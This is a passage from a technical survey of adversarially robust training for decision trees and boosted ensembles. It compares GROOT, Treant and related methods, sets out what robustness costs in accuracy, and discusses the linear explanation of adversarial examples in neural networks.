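A small example shows how this changes the choice of split. There are eight training points, four labelled +1 and four labelled −1, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1. Boosting is about to build its first tree, starting from a score of 0 with the squared-error loss (y − F)²/2. Then gᵢ = −yᵢ and hᵢ = 1. The labels add up to zero, so without penalties the XGBoost score is

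S = ½ [(sum of labels on the left)²/(points on the left) + (sum of labels on the right)²/(points on the right)].

The algorithm can choose among three features, each with a threshold of 0.50. The table shows where the points lie along each feature.

| Split | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.60 | Above 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 negative | 2 negative | 2 positive | 2 positive |
| B | 3 negative | none | none | 1 negative, 4 positive |
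| C | 1 positive | 4 negative | none | 3 positive |

The attacker can move only the points in the two middle columns across the threshold. The scores are:

| Split | No point moves | All go right | All go left | All change sides | Lowest of the four | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| C | 2.40 | 0.57 | 2.40 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |

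Ordinary training chooses A because it separates the classes perfectly. But if the four ambiguous points change sides, each side has two points of each class and the split is useless. Robust splitting chooses B, which misclassifies one point. The attacker can't move any point across B's threshold, so seven of the eight points stay correctly classified under attack, compared with four for A.

The four-outcome approximation overstates split C's worst-case score. It gives 0.57 because it includes only the cases where the attacker moves all four negative points or none. The true minimum is 0, which occurs when the attacker moves exactly three of them, leaving one point of each class on the left and three of each on the right. The approximation still selects B in this example, but on other data it could select a split like C over a safer one. Calzavara and colleagues make the same criticism, that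 the worst of the four outcomes doesn't bound the loss an attacker can cause.

The gains from Chen and colleagues' training carry over to other norms better than those from adversarial boosting. They trained only against L-infinity changes, but the L1 and L2 distances to adversarial examples also grew. For a single tree on the diabetes data, the average L1 distance rose from 0.075 to 0.204 and the average L2 distance from 0.065 to 0.204.

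### GROOT: a formula for the worst Gini score

Vos and Verwer designed an algorithm called GROOT, short for "Growing RObust Trees", that replaces the search for the worst outcome with a formula. It applies to the Gini impurity with two classes. At a candidate split, let L₀ and L₁ be the numbers of points of class 0 and class 1 that are certain to go left, R₀ and R₁ the numbers certain to go right, and I₀ and I₁ the numbers that the attacker can send either way. If the attacker sends y of the I₀ points and x of the I₁ points left, the weighted impurity is

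S(L₀ + y, L₁ + x, R₀ + I₀ − y, R₁ + I₁ − x).

A high impurity is bad for the tree, so the attacker maximises it. Vos and Verwer prove that this function is concave in x and y, which means that it has no separate local peaks to mislead a search. Setting its derivatives to zero shows that it peaks along a line, which simplifies to

(L₀ + y)/N₀ = (L₁ + x)/N₁,

where N₀ and N₁ are the total numbers of points in each class at the node. This is the condition that Chen and colleagues' algorithm searches for, that equal shares of both classes go left. GROOT calculates the point on the line that is nearest to the points' actual positions, so that the attacker moves few of them, then rounds it to whole numbers and keeps it within the limits I₀ and I₁. The calculation takes constant time however many points are ambiguous.

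If only class 1 has a reason to attack, the solution is even simpler:

x = L₁ᵗᵃʳᵍᵉᵗ − L₁, with L₁ᵗᵃʳᵍᵉᵗ = N₁L₀/N₀.

In split C, let class 1 be the negative points. One of the four positive points, or 25%, is on the left, so the attacker wants 25% of the negative points there too, which means leaving one and moving three. This raises the impurity from 0.2 to 0.5, the highest possible value for two equally common classes. The impurity of split B stays at 0.2. GROOT therefore scores B much better than C, whereas ordinary training scores them equally.

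GROOT also has a parameter, ρ, that sets the share of movable points the attacker can move. The algorithm returns the rest to their original sides before it calculates the worst outcome. Setting ρ = 0 removes the attacker, and ρ = 1 lets every point within reach move. In split C with ρ = 0.5, the attacker can move only two of the four negative points, and the impurity rises to 0.47 instead of 0.5. Vos and Verwer use malware to explain why a lower value might be chosen, since only some malware writers will rewrite their code to avoid detection. A lower value can improve average performance if the guess about attackers is right, but training no longer accounts for an attack on every point.

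The user can specify how an attacker can change each feature, instead of setting a single ε for all of them. A feature can be fixed, free to change by any amount, allowed only to increase or only to decrease, or given a different limit in each direction. The user also chooses which class's examples the attacker can change. For a spam filter, this could be spam alone, because spammers want their messages to pass as ordinary mail and few people want the reverse.

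These limits affect which thresholds are worth testing. Suppose a point has a value of 3.3 and can move by 0.2. An attacker can push it across any threshold between 3.1 and 3.5, and its original side changes at 3.3, so GROOT tests all three values. After choosing a split, GROOT sends each point to the side where the worst-case attacker would put it, picking at random among interchangeable points. The nodes further down then train on data that have already been attacked.

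### Treant: rules, costs and the loss under attack

*TREANT* describes the attacker by a list of rules and a budget. Each rule specifies which feature the attacker can change, the range of values in which the rule applies, how far the feature may move, and how much of the budget the change uses. On census data, for example, lowering stated education by one level uses 20 units, adding up to $2,000 of capital gains uses 50, and adding up to four working hours a week uses 100. An attacker with 60 units can lower education by three levels or raise capital gains once, but can't change working hours.

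Let A(x) be the set of all versions of x that the attacker can afford. Calzavara and colleagues define the loss under attack of a tree t as

Lᴬ(t) = Σᵢ max ℓ(t(z), yᵢ), over all z in A(xᵢ),

where ℓ measures the error on a single point. Treant tries to lower this quantity with each split. If the left leaf has the value u and the right leaf has the value v, the loss under attack is

Σ ℓ(u, yᵢ) over points certain to go left

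\+ Σ ℓ(v, yᵢ) over points certain to go right

\+ Σ max{ℓ(u, yᵢ), ℓ(v, yᵢ)} over points that can go either way.

This avoids the 2ᵐ combinations, because once u and v are fixed, the attacker sends each ambiguous point to whichever leaf gives it the higher loss. For common losses, the sum is convex in u and v, so a numerical solver can find the best values.

Treant has to choose good leaf values before the attack, whereas the score of Chen and colleagues lets the attacker move first and then refits the leaf values to the altered data. Suppose all eight points are ambiguous and all change sides. The classes are still perfectly separated, so the refitted score is as high as before, although a tree that was already trained would misclassify every point. The other three outcomes usually reveal the weakness of such a split. On splits A and C, Treant can do no better than set both leaves to 0, so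 neither split is better than no split. Split B lowers the sum of squared errors from 8 to 3.2.

Calculating the worst case correctly for each split doesn't protect the whole tree, as Calzavara and colleagues show with seven points. Three points, labelled −2, −1 and 0, are to the left of a threshold, and four points, all labelled 2, are to the right. The attacker can push the point labelled 0 across the threshold. The ordinary leaf values, −1 and 2, give a total squared error of 2 without an attack and 5 with one. The Treant algorithm chooses −1.5 and 1.6 instead, which reduces the error under attack to 3.7. With these values, the attacker's best move is still to push the point labelled 0 to the right, so Treant places it there.

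It then finds a split for the right leaf on a feature that the attacker can't change. One new leaf contains the 0 and a 2, so its best value is 1. The other contains the remaining 2s and gets the value 2. This split raises the tree's total error under attack from 3.7 to 3.75, even though it looks like an improvement, because the attacker can respond by leaving the 0 on the left. The 0's squared error there is 1.5² = 2.25, compared with 1 in the new leaf.

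Treant prevents this by requiring the error of the 0 in the right branch to stay at 2.25 or more, so that the attacker has no reason to change plans. Calzavara and colleagues call this property attack invariance. With the constraint, the new leaf gets the value 1.5 instead of 1, and the total error under attack falls to 3.0. Vos and Verwer acknowledge that attack invariance may explain why Treant did better than GROOT on some datasets, since GROOT has no such safeguard for deeper trees.

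Treant also has limitations. To keep track of costs, it allows each path from the root to a leaf to test any feature the attacker can change at most once. It trains the trees in a random forest separately, so no tree learns to compensate for another's weaknesses. Calzavara and colleagues leave fixing this to future work.

### Lowering a bound for the whole ensemble

Boosting builds its trees in sequence, so each new tree can take account of what an attacker could do to the earlier ones. Andriushchenko and Hein use this by training on the worst-leaf sum, the certificate that adds up the worst reachable leaf of every tree. Let G̃ᵢ be this sum for training point i and the trees built so far. With the exponential loss, the loss after adding a new tree f is, under every allowed change, at most

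exp(−G̃ᵢ − min yᵢf(xᵢ + δ)), where the minimum is over |δₖ| ≤ ε for every feature k.

The first term doesn't depend on the new tree, so it acts as a weight, exp(−G̃ᵢ), on point i. Suppose the ensemble classifies a point correctly with a functional margin of 2, but the worst-leaf sum is −0.5. Ordinary boosting gives this point a weight of exp(−2), or 0.14, so the point has little influence on the new tree. Robust boosting gives it a weight of exp(0.5), or 1.65, because an attack may cause the existing trees to misclassify it. Chen and colleagues' version of XGBoost doesn't weight points this way, because it calculates gᵢ and hᵢ from the model's score on the unaltered point.

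The algorithm builds each tree one split at a time. Let w be the value of the left leaf and w + v the value of the right leaf. A point more than ε from the threshold gets the value on its own side, and a point within ε gets whichever value is worse for its label. The sum of the resulting loss bounds is convex in w and v, so the best leaf values are easy to find. The algorithm repeats this for thresholds at about xᵢⱼ − ε and xᵢⱼ + ε, just outside the range over which an attack can move each training point. If a range of thresholds is equally good, the algorithm chooses the middle, whereas ordinary split scores leave such ties unresolved.

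As in Treant, a split can lower the loss at its node and still make the whole tree worse. Training scores each split using only the points that can reach the node, and ignores the other leaves those points can reach. Suppose the earlier trees contribute nothing, and two points, P and Q, can both reach a leaf with value 0. P can also reach a leaf in another branch that contributes −0.5 to P's correct class. A new split raises P's contribution in the current branch from 0 to 1 and lowers Q's from 0 to −0.2. Within the branch, the total loss falls from 2 to e⁻¹ + e⁰·² = 1.59. But the attacker can still send P to the other branch, so P's worst case stays at −0.5, and the bound for the whole tree rises from e⁰·⁵ + 1 = 2.65 to e⁰·⁵ + e⁰·² = 2.87.

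Andriushchenko and Hein solve this by pruning. After building a tree, the algorithm works back from the leaves and removes splits according to their effect on the bound for the whole tree. At the extreme, only the root split remains. With no other branches in the tree, that split's local bound is the bound for the whole tree, so every new tree is guaranteed to lower the bound on the robust training loss. Andriushchenko and Hein report that pruning leaves a single split extremely rarely.

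For ensembles of stumps, the algorithm can minimise the exact robust loss, using the formula described earlier. It has to evaluate each new stump together with all earlier stumps on the same feature, because the attacker chooses one value of that feature for all of them. Minimising the simpler bound instead cut training time to about a quarter on average and gave very similar robust test errors.

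### Optimal trees and relabelling

All these algorithms choose one split at a time, so an early choice may rule out a better tree. Andriushchenko and Hein note that finding the best tree is NP-complete even without an attacker, although modern solvers can do it for problems of moderate size. In 2022, Vos and Verwer extended this approach to robust trees by minimising the number of errors instead of a smooth loss. A training point counts as an error if any leaf an attacker can move it to has the wrong label. This condition covers the worst attack, so a single integer program can choose the features, thresholds and leaf labels together. This finds the most robust tree of a given size on the training data, but the search is practical only for small trees.

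A related calculation gives a limit on how well any classifier can do. As with the overlapping classes discussed earlier, if two training points with different labels differ by at most 2ε in every feature, every classifier makes a robust error on at least one of them. The largest number of such pairs that share no points is therefore a lower bound on the number of robust training errors, and standard matching algorithms find it quickly. If a trained tree makes hardly more errors than this, a better algorithm can't reduce them much.

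Vos and Verwer also proposed relabelling, a repair for finished trees that keeps all the splits and changes only the classes that the leaves predict. In split C, the ordinary labels are "negative" on the left and "positive" on the right. Only the three positive points on the right stay correctly classified under attack, because the attacker can move all four negative points across the threshold, and the positive point on the left is misclassified anyway. If the left leaf also predicts "positive", all four positive points are safe, but the tree gives every input the same answer.

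For larger trees, the method builds a graph that connects two points if they have different labels and can reach the same leaf. Connected points can't both be safe, so the method looks for the largest set of points with no connections among them. This problem is NP-hard for general graphs, but it can be solved in polynomial time here because every connection joins a positive point to a negative one. Relabelling can also improve a random forest one tree at a time. It doesn't carry over directly to boosted trees, because their leaves contain numbers instead of classes.

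### Guarantees, running time and types of ensemble

The methods differ in how much of the model their training objective covers. In the table, n is the number of training points and r is the number of attacker rules.

| Method | What training controls | Attacker | Growth in training time | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial boosting | Average loss on original and attacked points | Depends on the attack used | Ordinary training plus an attack in every round | Boosted trees |
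| Chen and colleagues, four outcomes | Approximate worst case of each split | L-infinity | n log n | Boosted trees, forests |
| GROOT | Worst Gini score of each split | Limits for each feature | n log n | Forests |
| Treant | Loss under attack of each tree | Rules with costs | n² · 2ʳ | Forests |
| Andriushchenko and Hein | Upper bound on the loss of the whole ensemble | L-infinity | n² | Boosted stumps and trees |
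| Optimal robust tree | Number of errors under attack, exactly | Limits for each feature | Exponential in the worst case | Single trees |

These objectives refer only to the training data, so a new input still needs its own certificate. For a forest with equal votes, the individual trees can provide one. If more than half of the trees classify the input correctly under every allowed change, the forest does too, because those trees outvote the rest. Making each tree robust separately is therefore a reasonable way to train a forest, but it is stricter than necessary. Even if every tree is vulnerable to some change, the forest can be safe as long as each change fools only a minority of the trees.

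In boosted models, the trees have unequal influence and depend on one another, so robust individual splits are weaker evidence that the final decision is robust. Andriushchenko and Hein's bound covers the sum of all the trees, but it can combine leaves that no single input could reach together, so training may prepare the model for attacks that can't happen.

The best method also depends on the attacker. In *TREANT*, Calzavara and colleagues tested Chen and colleagues' trees against attackers limited by rules and costs, and found that the trees were usually easier to fool than those from adversarial boosting. Andriushchenko and Hein used L-infinity attacks and found Chen and colleagues' trees harder to fool on six of eight tasks. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues designed their splits for attackers who can move every feature equally far in both directions, whereas many of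 the rules in *TREANT* allow changes in only one direction.

In practice, the choice of method often depends on running time. Vos and Verwer trained single trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets and found GROOT about a hundred times as fast as Treant on average. Gerlach and colleagues limited their three larger datasets to 10,000 records and gave each method up to 48 hours per dataset for training, tuning and verification. Treant still often ran out of time on those three datasets, as did the simplest baseline, a random forest trained on copies of the data with random noise. Considering both training time and accuracy under attack, Gerlach and colleagues judged forests trained with either GROOT or Chen and colleagues' four-outcome rule to be clearly the best.

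## How much accuracy does robust tree training cost?

With robust training, trees often lose little or no accuracy on unaltered data, but on a few datasets the loss has reached five to nine percentage points. In the broadest recent comparison, Gerlach and colleagues (2025) trained models with two ordinary and six robust methods on six tabular datasets. They tuned every method for accuracy both with and without an attack, and ran the experiment seven times.

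The table gives median accuracy before and after the worst allowed change for the ordinary forest and three of the most robust methods: forests trained with GROOT, forests trained with Chen and colleagues' four-outcome rule, and Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted stumps. The second column gives the accuracy of a model that always predicts the most common class, which no attack can lower.

| Dataset | Constant prediction | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Four-outcome forest | Robust boosted stumps |
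|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 40% | 97% → 86% | 97% → 86% | 95% → 88% | 94% → 83% |
| Ionosphere | 64% | 92% → 83% | 94% → 92% | 94% → 88% | 92% → 90% |
| German credit | 70% | 73% → 70% | 70% → 69% | 74% → 71% | 73% → 72% |
| Malware prediction | 50% | 58% → 41% | 59% → 58% | 60% → 57% | 60% → 60% |
| Adult | at most 76% | 85% → 84% | 85% → 84% | 85% → 85% | 85% → 85% |
| IEEE-CIS fraud | 57% or 78% | 77% → 10% | 77% → 76% | 76% → 73% | 78% → 78% |

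On the fraud data, GROOT matches the ordinary forest's 77% accuracy and raises accuracy under attack from 10% to 76%. On Adult, robust training also doesn't reduce accuracy, but the attack barely lowers the ordinary forest's accuracy. The wine and ionosphere test sets contain only about 36 and 70 records, so differences of two or three points on them mean little.

Comparing against the ordinary forest may also understate how much accuracy robust training loses. The ordinary forest's settings were a compromise between accuracy and robustness, so it may already have given up some accuracy. On the German credit data, it reached 73% before an attack and 70% after it, while a forest trained on randomly perturbed copies of the data reached 78% before and 50% after.

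The four-outcome rule did worse in boosted trees than in forests. On the fraud data, its boosted version scored 74% before an attack and 41% after it. Gerlach and colleagues couldn't explain why the boosted version gained so little robustness in their experiments.

### Has the model learned anything?

A model can become robust by ignoring its inputs. On the German credit data, approving every applicant gives 70% accuracy under any attack. The study's best robust accuracy on this data is 72%, or four more correct decisions among 200 test applicants, and GROOT's forest does no better than approving everyone.

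Gerlach and colleagues suspected this problem in some of their ordinary boosted trees, whose results on the fraud data varied widely between runs. It could also affect the robust models on that dataset, but checking this requires the share of fraudulent payments in their sample, which they don't give. They say that they moved the class ratio towards the ratio of the logarithms, so that e² to e would become 2 to 1. This rule is ambiguous because it gives different results for counts and percentages. The original data contain 569,877 legitimate and 20,663 fraudulent payments. Using the logarithms of these counts, legitimate payments would make up 57% of the sample, while using the logarithms of the percentages, 96.5 and 3.5, they would make up 78%.

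If 78% of the payments were legitimate, a model that approved every payment would match the boosted stumps' 78% accuracy with and without an attack. A legitimate share of 57% is more likely, because at 78% such a model would have beaten the ordinary forest that tuning for both goals selected, which scored 77% without an attack and 10% under one. In the tabular comparison by Kireev and colleagues, a forest reached 83.6% on a version of these data with equal classes, so 77% is plausible for a model that has learned something from a sample with a 57% majority. Detection rates for fraudulent and legitimate payments would show whether the stumps approved every payment.

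The same check changes how some of GROOT's first results look. In 2020, Vos and Verwer compared single trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. They found that all the methods were accurate on unaltered data and GROOT raised average accuracy under attack by about 21 percentage points over ordinary trees. The next table compares accuracy under attack with the share of the most common class for nine of the datasets.

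| Dataset | Constant prediction | Ordinary tree | GROOT | Treant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email | 60.6% | 34.0% | 87.4% | 83.7% |
| Breast cancer | 62.7% | 34.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Ionosphere | 64.1% | 71.2% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Blood donors | 76.2% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| Survival after surgery | 73.5% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 70.6% |
| Climate model crashes | 91.5% | 74.8% | 90.2% | 91.5% |
| Brain signals (planning or relaxing) | 71.4% | 46.8% | 67.6% | 70.9% |
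| Heart scans | 79.4% | 74.9% | 75.3% | 71.9% |
| Sonar echoes | 53.4% | 4.9% | 43.2% | 50.0% |

On the first three datasets, GROOT's trees withstand attack and do far better than a model that always predicts the majority class, but on the last five they do worse than that model. Treant's 91.5% accuracy on the climate data only matches it, since 91.5% of the examples belong to the majority class. Robust training can therefore improve greatly on a fragile ordinary tree without producing a useful classifier.

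Vos and Verwer initially attributed the ties on the blood-donor and surgery data to predictive features whose values lie more than 0.1 apart. A year later, *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2021) showed that no classifier can beat constant prediction on the blood-donor data at this budget. (The 76.9% is slightly above this limit because it averages five trees, each tested on a different fifth of the data, while the limit applies to one classifier on all of it.) The tie on the blood-donor data therefore can't show whether robust training reduces accuracy.

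### What the 2019 experiments lost

Chen and colleagues compared ordinary and robust boosted trees on 11 tasks. Robust training left accuracy at 98.0% on all ten handwritten digits and at 90.3% on clothing images. It lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 70.9% on HIGGS, the particle-physics data, and from 87.7% to 84.7% on forest cover type. For five tasks with two classes, they also computed the exact average L-infinity distance to the nearest adversarial example:

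| Task | Training budget | Accuracy, ordinary → robust | Average distance, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 99.8% → 99.7% | 0.064 → 0.315 |
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% → 97.8% | 0.201 → 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% → 78.6% | 0.047 → 0.114 |
| Contest data (ijcnn1) | 0.1 | 98.0% → 95.9% | 0.031 → 0.037 |
| Non-coding RNA (cod-rna) | 0.2 | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.054 |

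Robustness improved least on the tasks where accuracy fell most. On the digits, the average adversarial distance grew almost fivefold while accuracy fell by a tenth of a percentage point. On cod-rna, the distance grew by about 60% and accuracy fell by 8.5 points. The cod-rna model was trained against changes of up to 0.2, but its average adversarial distance was only 0.054 after training. When changes as large as 0.2 are allowed, many training points can cross almost any threshold, so training may have rejected useful splits for the sake of robustness that wasn't achievable.

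Andriushchenko and Hein used a budget of 0.025 on cod-rna and compared four ways of training boosted trees of depth 4:

| Training method | Test error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.4% | 37.6% |
| Adversarial boosting | 10.9% | 24.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | 10.2% | 24.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Hein | 6.9% | 21.3% |

Chen and colleagues' method raised the ordinary test error by 6.8 points. Andriushchenko and Hein's method raised it by 3.5 points and achieved a lower robust error, so about half of the first method's increase on this task was avoidable.

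Andriushchenko and Hein's newer method produced trees with a lower robust error than Chen and colleagues' trees on all eight tasks, but a higher ordinary error on five of them. On diabetes, for example, Andriushchenko and Hein's trees had a robust error of 35.7% and an ordinary error of 27.3%, compared with 40.3% and 22.1% for Chen and colleagues' trees. When Andriushchenko and Hein varied the budget, accuracy consistently fell as the budget grew, except for a slight gain in telling sandals from sneakers.

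Some robust models are more accurate than ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues' robust single tree scored 98.6% on the ionosphere data, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary tree. They suggest that robust splitting favours thresholds with few points nearby, which also protects against random noise in the training data. The worst-case score of a split can't exceed its ordinary score, so robust splitting is also more cautious, which can limit overfitting. These gains are uncertain because the test sets are small. The ionosphere gain is a difference of four records out of 70. On the diabetes data, robust training made a single tree misclassify nine more of the 154 test records and boosted trees misclassify two fewer.

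A training method can improve robustness without modelling the attack. Buijs changed the split score to favour properties that seemed to protect trees against altered malicious records. On average, the best version made single trees 3.2% more accurate but 5.5% less robust than an existing robust method did. It made forests 2.4% more accurate and 2.9% more robust than the existing method did.

### When a loss is unavoidable

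Whether robustness must reduce accuracy depends on how close together the classes are. No classifier can protect both of two points with different labels if they are at most 2ε apart in the L-infinity norm. If they are more than ε apart, the classifier can protect one and still label the other correctly when nobody alters it, but if they are ε apart or less, protecting one means misclassifying the other even before an attack.

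Suppose a dataset has seven healthy patients and three ill ones, and each ill patient is within ε of a different healthy one. A classifier could get all ten right without an attack, but no classifier can get more than seven right under attack. Any classifier that reaches seven must get one patient in each of the three close pairs right under every allowed change. Those changes include turning that patient into the other one in the pair, so the classifier gives both the same label and gets the other wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 70% with or without an attack, the same as calling everyone healthy.

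If the ill patients were instead 1.5ε from the nearest healthy one, a classifier could treat everything within ε of a healthy patient as healthy and still recognise the ill patients when their records are unaltered. It would get all ten patients right before an attack and seven under attack. A classifier that calls everyone healthy also makes three errors under attack, so training that counts only those errors may produce it instead, losing accuracy unnecessarily even though perfect robustness is impossible. Training can favour the more accurate classifier by also rewarding correct decisions on unaltered records, or by assuming, as GROOT's parameter ρ allows, that only some points will move.

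Relying on a predictive but fragile feature can also make a loss of accuracy unavoidable. Suppose 50 patients are ill and 50 are healthy. Feature A is 0.49 for every healthy patient and 0.51 for every ill one, so an ordinary tree can separate them perfectly. Feature B is either 0 or 1 and indicates the right class for 35 patients in each group. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker can erase the difference in A but can't change B. For each value of B, each of the 15 patients in the smaller class can be paired with a different patient in the larger class who is 0.02 away. Any classifier must make at least one robust error on each of these 30 pairs. The best robust classifier uses B alone, and its accuracy is 70% instead of 100%.

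For real data, the matching calculation from the previous section finds the largest number of such pairs. Vos and Verwer prove that the resulting accuracy limit is exact for the given points. Removing one suitably chosen point from each pair leaves no two points with different labels that can reach each other, so some classifier gets all the remaining points right under attack. At a budget of 0.1, they found no conflicts in a dataset about faults in printing cylinders, but on the blood-donor data the limit had already fallen to the majority class's share of the data. They recommend budgets between these extremes, where an attack matters but a useful classifier is still possible.

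Trees of limited depth may not reach this limit, so Vos and Verwer also computed the most robust small trees, mostly of depth 1 or 2, on the training data. Some of these trees reached the limit for any classifier. GROOT's robust accuracy was within 5% of the optimal tree's in most cases, and about 13% below it in the worst. On test data from eight datasets, average robust accuracy was 73.5% for the best solver-based method and 72.6% for GROOT, a difference smaller than the standard errors. For small trees, choosing splits one at a time, as GROOT does, therefore seems to lose little robustness, although Vos and Verwer also constructed a dataset on which both GROOT and Treant fail to find any useful split.

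On handwritten digits, most of the accuracy loss is avoidable. Images of a 2 and a 6 are usually far more than twice the budget of 0.3 apart, and robust splitting can move thresholds into the gap between black and white, so robust training lowered accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point. On HIGGS, the regions containing examples of the other class were 0.099 away on average, about twice the training budget of 0.05, which means many records probably conflict with records of the other class. It is unclear how much of the five-point loss this explains, because the robust model's average adversarial distance was at most 0.022, well below its training budget.

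### Deeper trees and longer training

Robust trees sometimes need more splits to be as accurate as ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues increased the depth from 4 to 6 for handwritten 2s and 6s, from 6 to 8 for breast cancer and from 4 to 5 for cod-rna, and kept it the same for their other eight tasks. Going from depth 4 to 6 raises the maximum number of leaves per tree from 16 to 64. Robust trees likely need the extra splits because a robust split often separates the classes less cleanly than the best ordinary one. Chen and colleagues note that neural networks also need more capacity to stay accurate under adversarial training.

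Deeper trees can lose less accuracy to robust training. On cod-rna, with the same training budget and closely related training methods, Andriushchenko and Hein found that robustness added 6.5 points to the test error of boosted stumps but only 3.5 to that of depth-4 trees. Their much deeper trees for all ten digits and for clothing images used only a small fraction of the possible splits, because each leaf had to contain at least 100 training images. Adding more trees can also help. With 20 trees, Chen and colleagues' robust digit model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, but it caught up as boosting continued. Extra depth isn't always enough, since their robust cod-rna model was deeper than the ordinary one and still lost 8.5 points.

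Robust training methods differ far more in how much they lengthen training than in how much accuracy they lose. In the experiments by Gerlach and colleagues, GROOT took 2 to 14 times as long to train as an ordinary forest, and the four-outcome rule took 2 to 7 times as long. On the fraud data, GROOT took about 2.5 seconds and the four-outcome rule about 2.2, compared with 0.3 for an ordinary forest. Robust boosted stumps took 47 minutes on the same data, roughly 1,300 times as long as ordinary boosted trees. Treant took 48 minutes on the ionosphere dataset, which has only 351 records. These times exclude tuning and depend on the size of the tuned models and on code quality, so they are only a rough guide to the speed of the algorithms.

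The slow methods quickly become impractical as datasets grow. If training time grew at the quadratic worst-case rate given earlier, the robust boosted stumps would need more than three days to train on ten times as much fraud data. Vos and Verwer report in the 2021 version of their paper that GROOT trains both trees and forests in seconds to minutes.

### The same trade-off in neural networks

In the fraud experiments described earlier, Kireev and colleagues protected trees and a neural network against the same priced attacks, so the two can be compared directly. The trees used robust embeddings, and the network, TabNet, used adversarial training. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy on unaltered records each model lost compared with its ordinary version.

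| Model | IEEE-CIS, $10 | BAF, $1 | Credit, $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.6 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| LightGBM | 1.9 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| TabNet | 4.1 | 4.6 | 10.3 |

The trees lost less accuracy on two datasets, and the network lost less on BAF, where it was also more accurate under attack than either tree ensemble. On Credit, LightGBM and TabNet were equally accurate under attack, but TabNet lost almost three times as much clean accuracy. The comparison covers only one kind of network and one set of prices per dataset, and the network was trained with robust embeddings while the trees used robust splitting. Still, it shows that networks don't have a general advantage in this trade-off.

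On images, the accuracy that networks lose to robust training depends heavily on whether the user needs a certificate. The best ordinary networks classify more than 99% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The most robust network on the RobustBench ranking, with entries up to 2024, classifies 93.6% correctly, so resistance to known attacks lowers accuracy by about six points. The certified network by Melis and colleagues, at the same budget of 8/255, classifies 53.7% correctly, a loss of more than 45 points. On handwritten digits, where the classes are far apart, the same group's certified network loses at most 1.2 points.

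Networks lose this additional accuracy because their certificates depend on training that keeps the bounds tight. Tree ensembles small enough for exact search don't need such training to get a certificate, but larger ones benefit from it. On the cod-rna task, adding up each tree's worst leaf gave an upper bound of 47.1% on the ordinary model's robust error, when the true error was 37.6%. For Andriushchenko and Hein's robustly trained model, the bound was 21.4% and the true error was 21.3%.

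## Do vulnerable trees refute the linear explanation of adversarial examples?

Vulnerable trees show that a model can have adversarial examples without being close to linear. But two kinds of model can have the same weakness for different reasons, so the trees don't show what makes neural networks vulnerable. Experiments on linear models and on networks themselves provide better evidence on that question.

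### How small changes add up in a linear model

The first researchers to study adversarial examples in neural networks suspected that the networks were too non-linear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite. They started with a linear score, w·x + b, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a vector of changes η to the input, the score becomes

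w·(x + η) + b = w·x + b + w·η.

The last term is the sum of the products wₖηₖ. If no feature may change by more than ε, each product is largest when ηₖ is +ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. The largest possible change in the score is therefore

ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|wₙ| = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. If the average absolute weight is m, this equals εmn. The L-infinity size of the change is still ε, but its effect on the score grows with the number of features. With an average weight of 0.1 and a change of one brightness step per pixel (1/255), the score can move by 0.3 for a digit image with 784 pixels. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it can move by 59.

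Goodfellow and colleagues tried this attack on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel could change by 0.25.

They then argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Rectified linear units, or ReLUs, pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Maxout units output the largest of several weighted sums. Designers choose such units because nearly linear networks are easier to train. Around a given input, the network's gradient then plays the role of w, and the attack becomes

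η = ε sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method. A single step with ε = 0.25 made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple attack as evidence that networks are nearly linear.

The linear explanation also accounts for why different models share adversarial examples. The best attack on a linear model has the same direction for every input, so models that learn similar weights should be vulnerable to the same examples. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an example made for the network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The average of nearly linear functions is also nearly linear, so averaging several models offers little protection. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified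 91.1% of the examples made to fool it.

### What trees contradict

Kantchelian and colleagues objected in 2016 that boosted trees are extremely non-linear and yet were even easier to fool than the neural network in their benchmark. The force of this objection depends on which of these claims it targets:

- Linearity is sufficient, so every linear model with enough features has adversarial examples.
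- Linearity is necessary, so a model that is far from linear has none.
- Linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples in neural networks.

Vulnerable trees contradict the claim that linearity is necessary for adversarial examples. A linear approximation to a tree ensemble has zero slope at almost every input, so it predicts that no small change has any effect. This part of the objection requires only that trees be vulnerable, which exact searches have established for many ensembles. It doesn't depend on the doubtful ranking of trees and networks in the 2016 benchmark.

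Goodfellow and colleagues come close to saying that linearity is necessary for adversarial examples, though they never say so outright. They describe adversarial examples as "a result of models being too linear, rather than too nonlinear", and they hope that better optimisation methods will make it possible to train less linear models that resist attack. They also criticise linear models for being unable to stay constant near the training points while giving different points different outputs. Tree ensembles can do this, because almost every training point lies inside a box where the score is constant, but a tiny box gives little protection.

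Trees don't contradict the claim that linearity is sufficient. Only a linear model without adversarial examples could do that.

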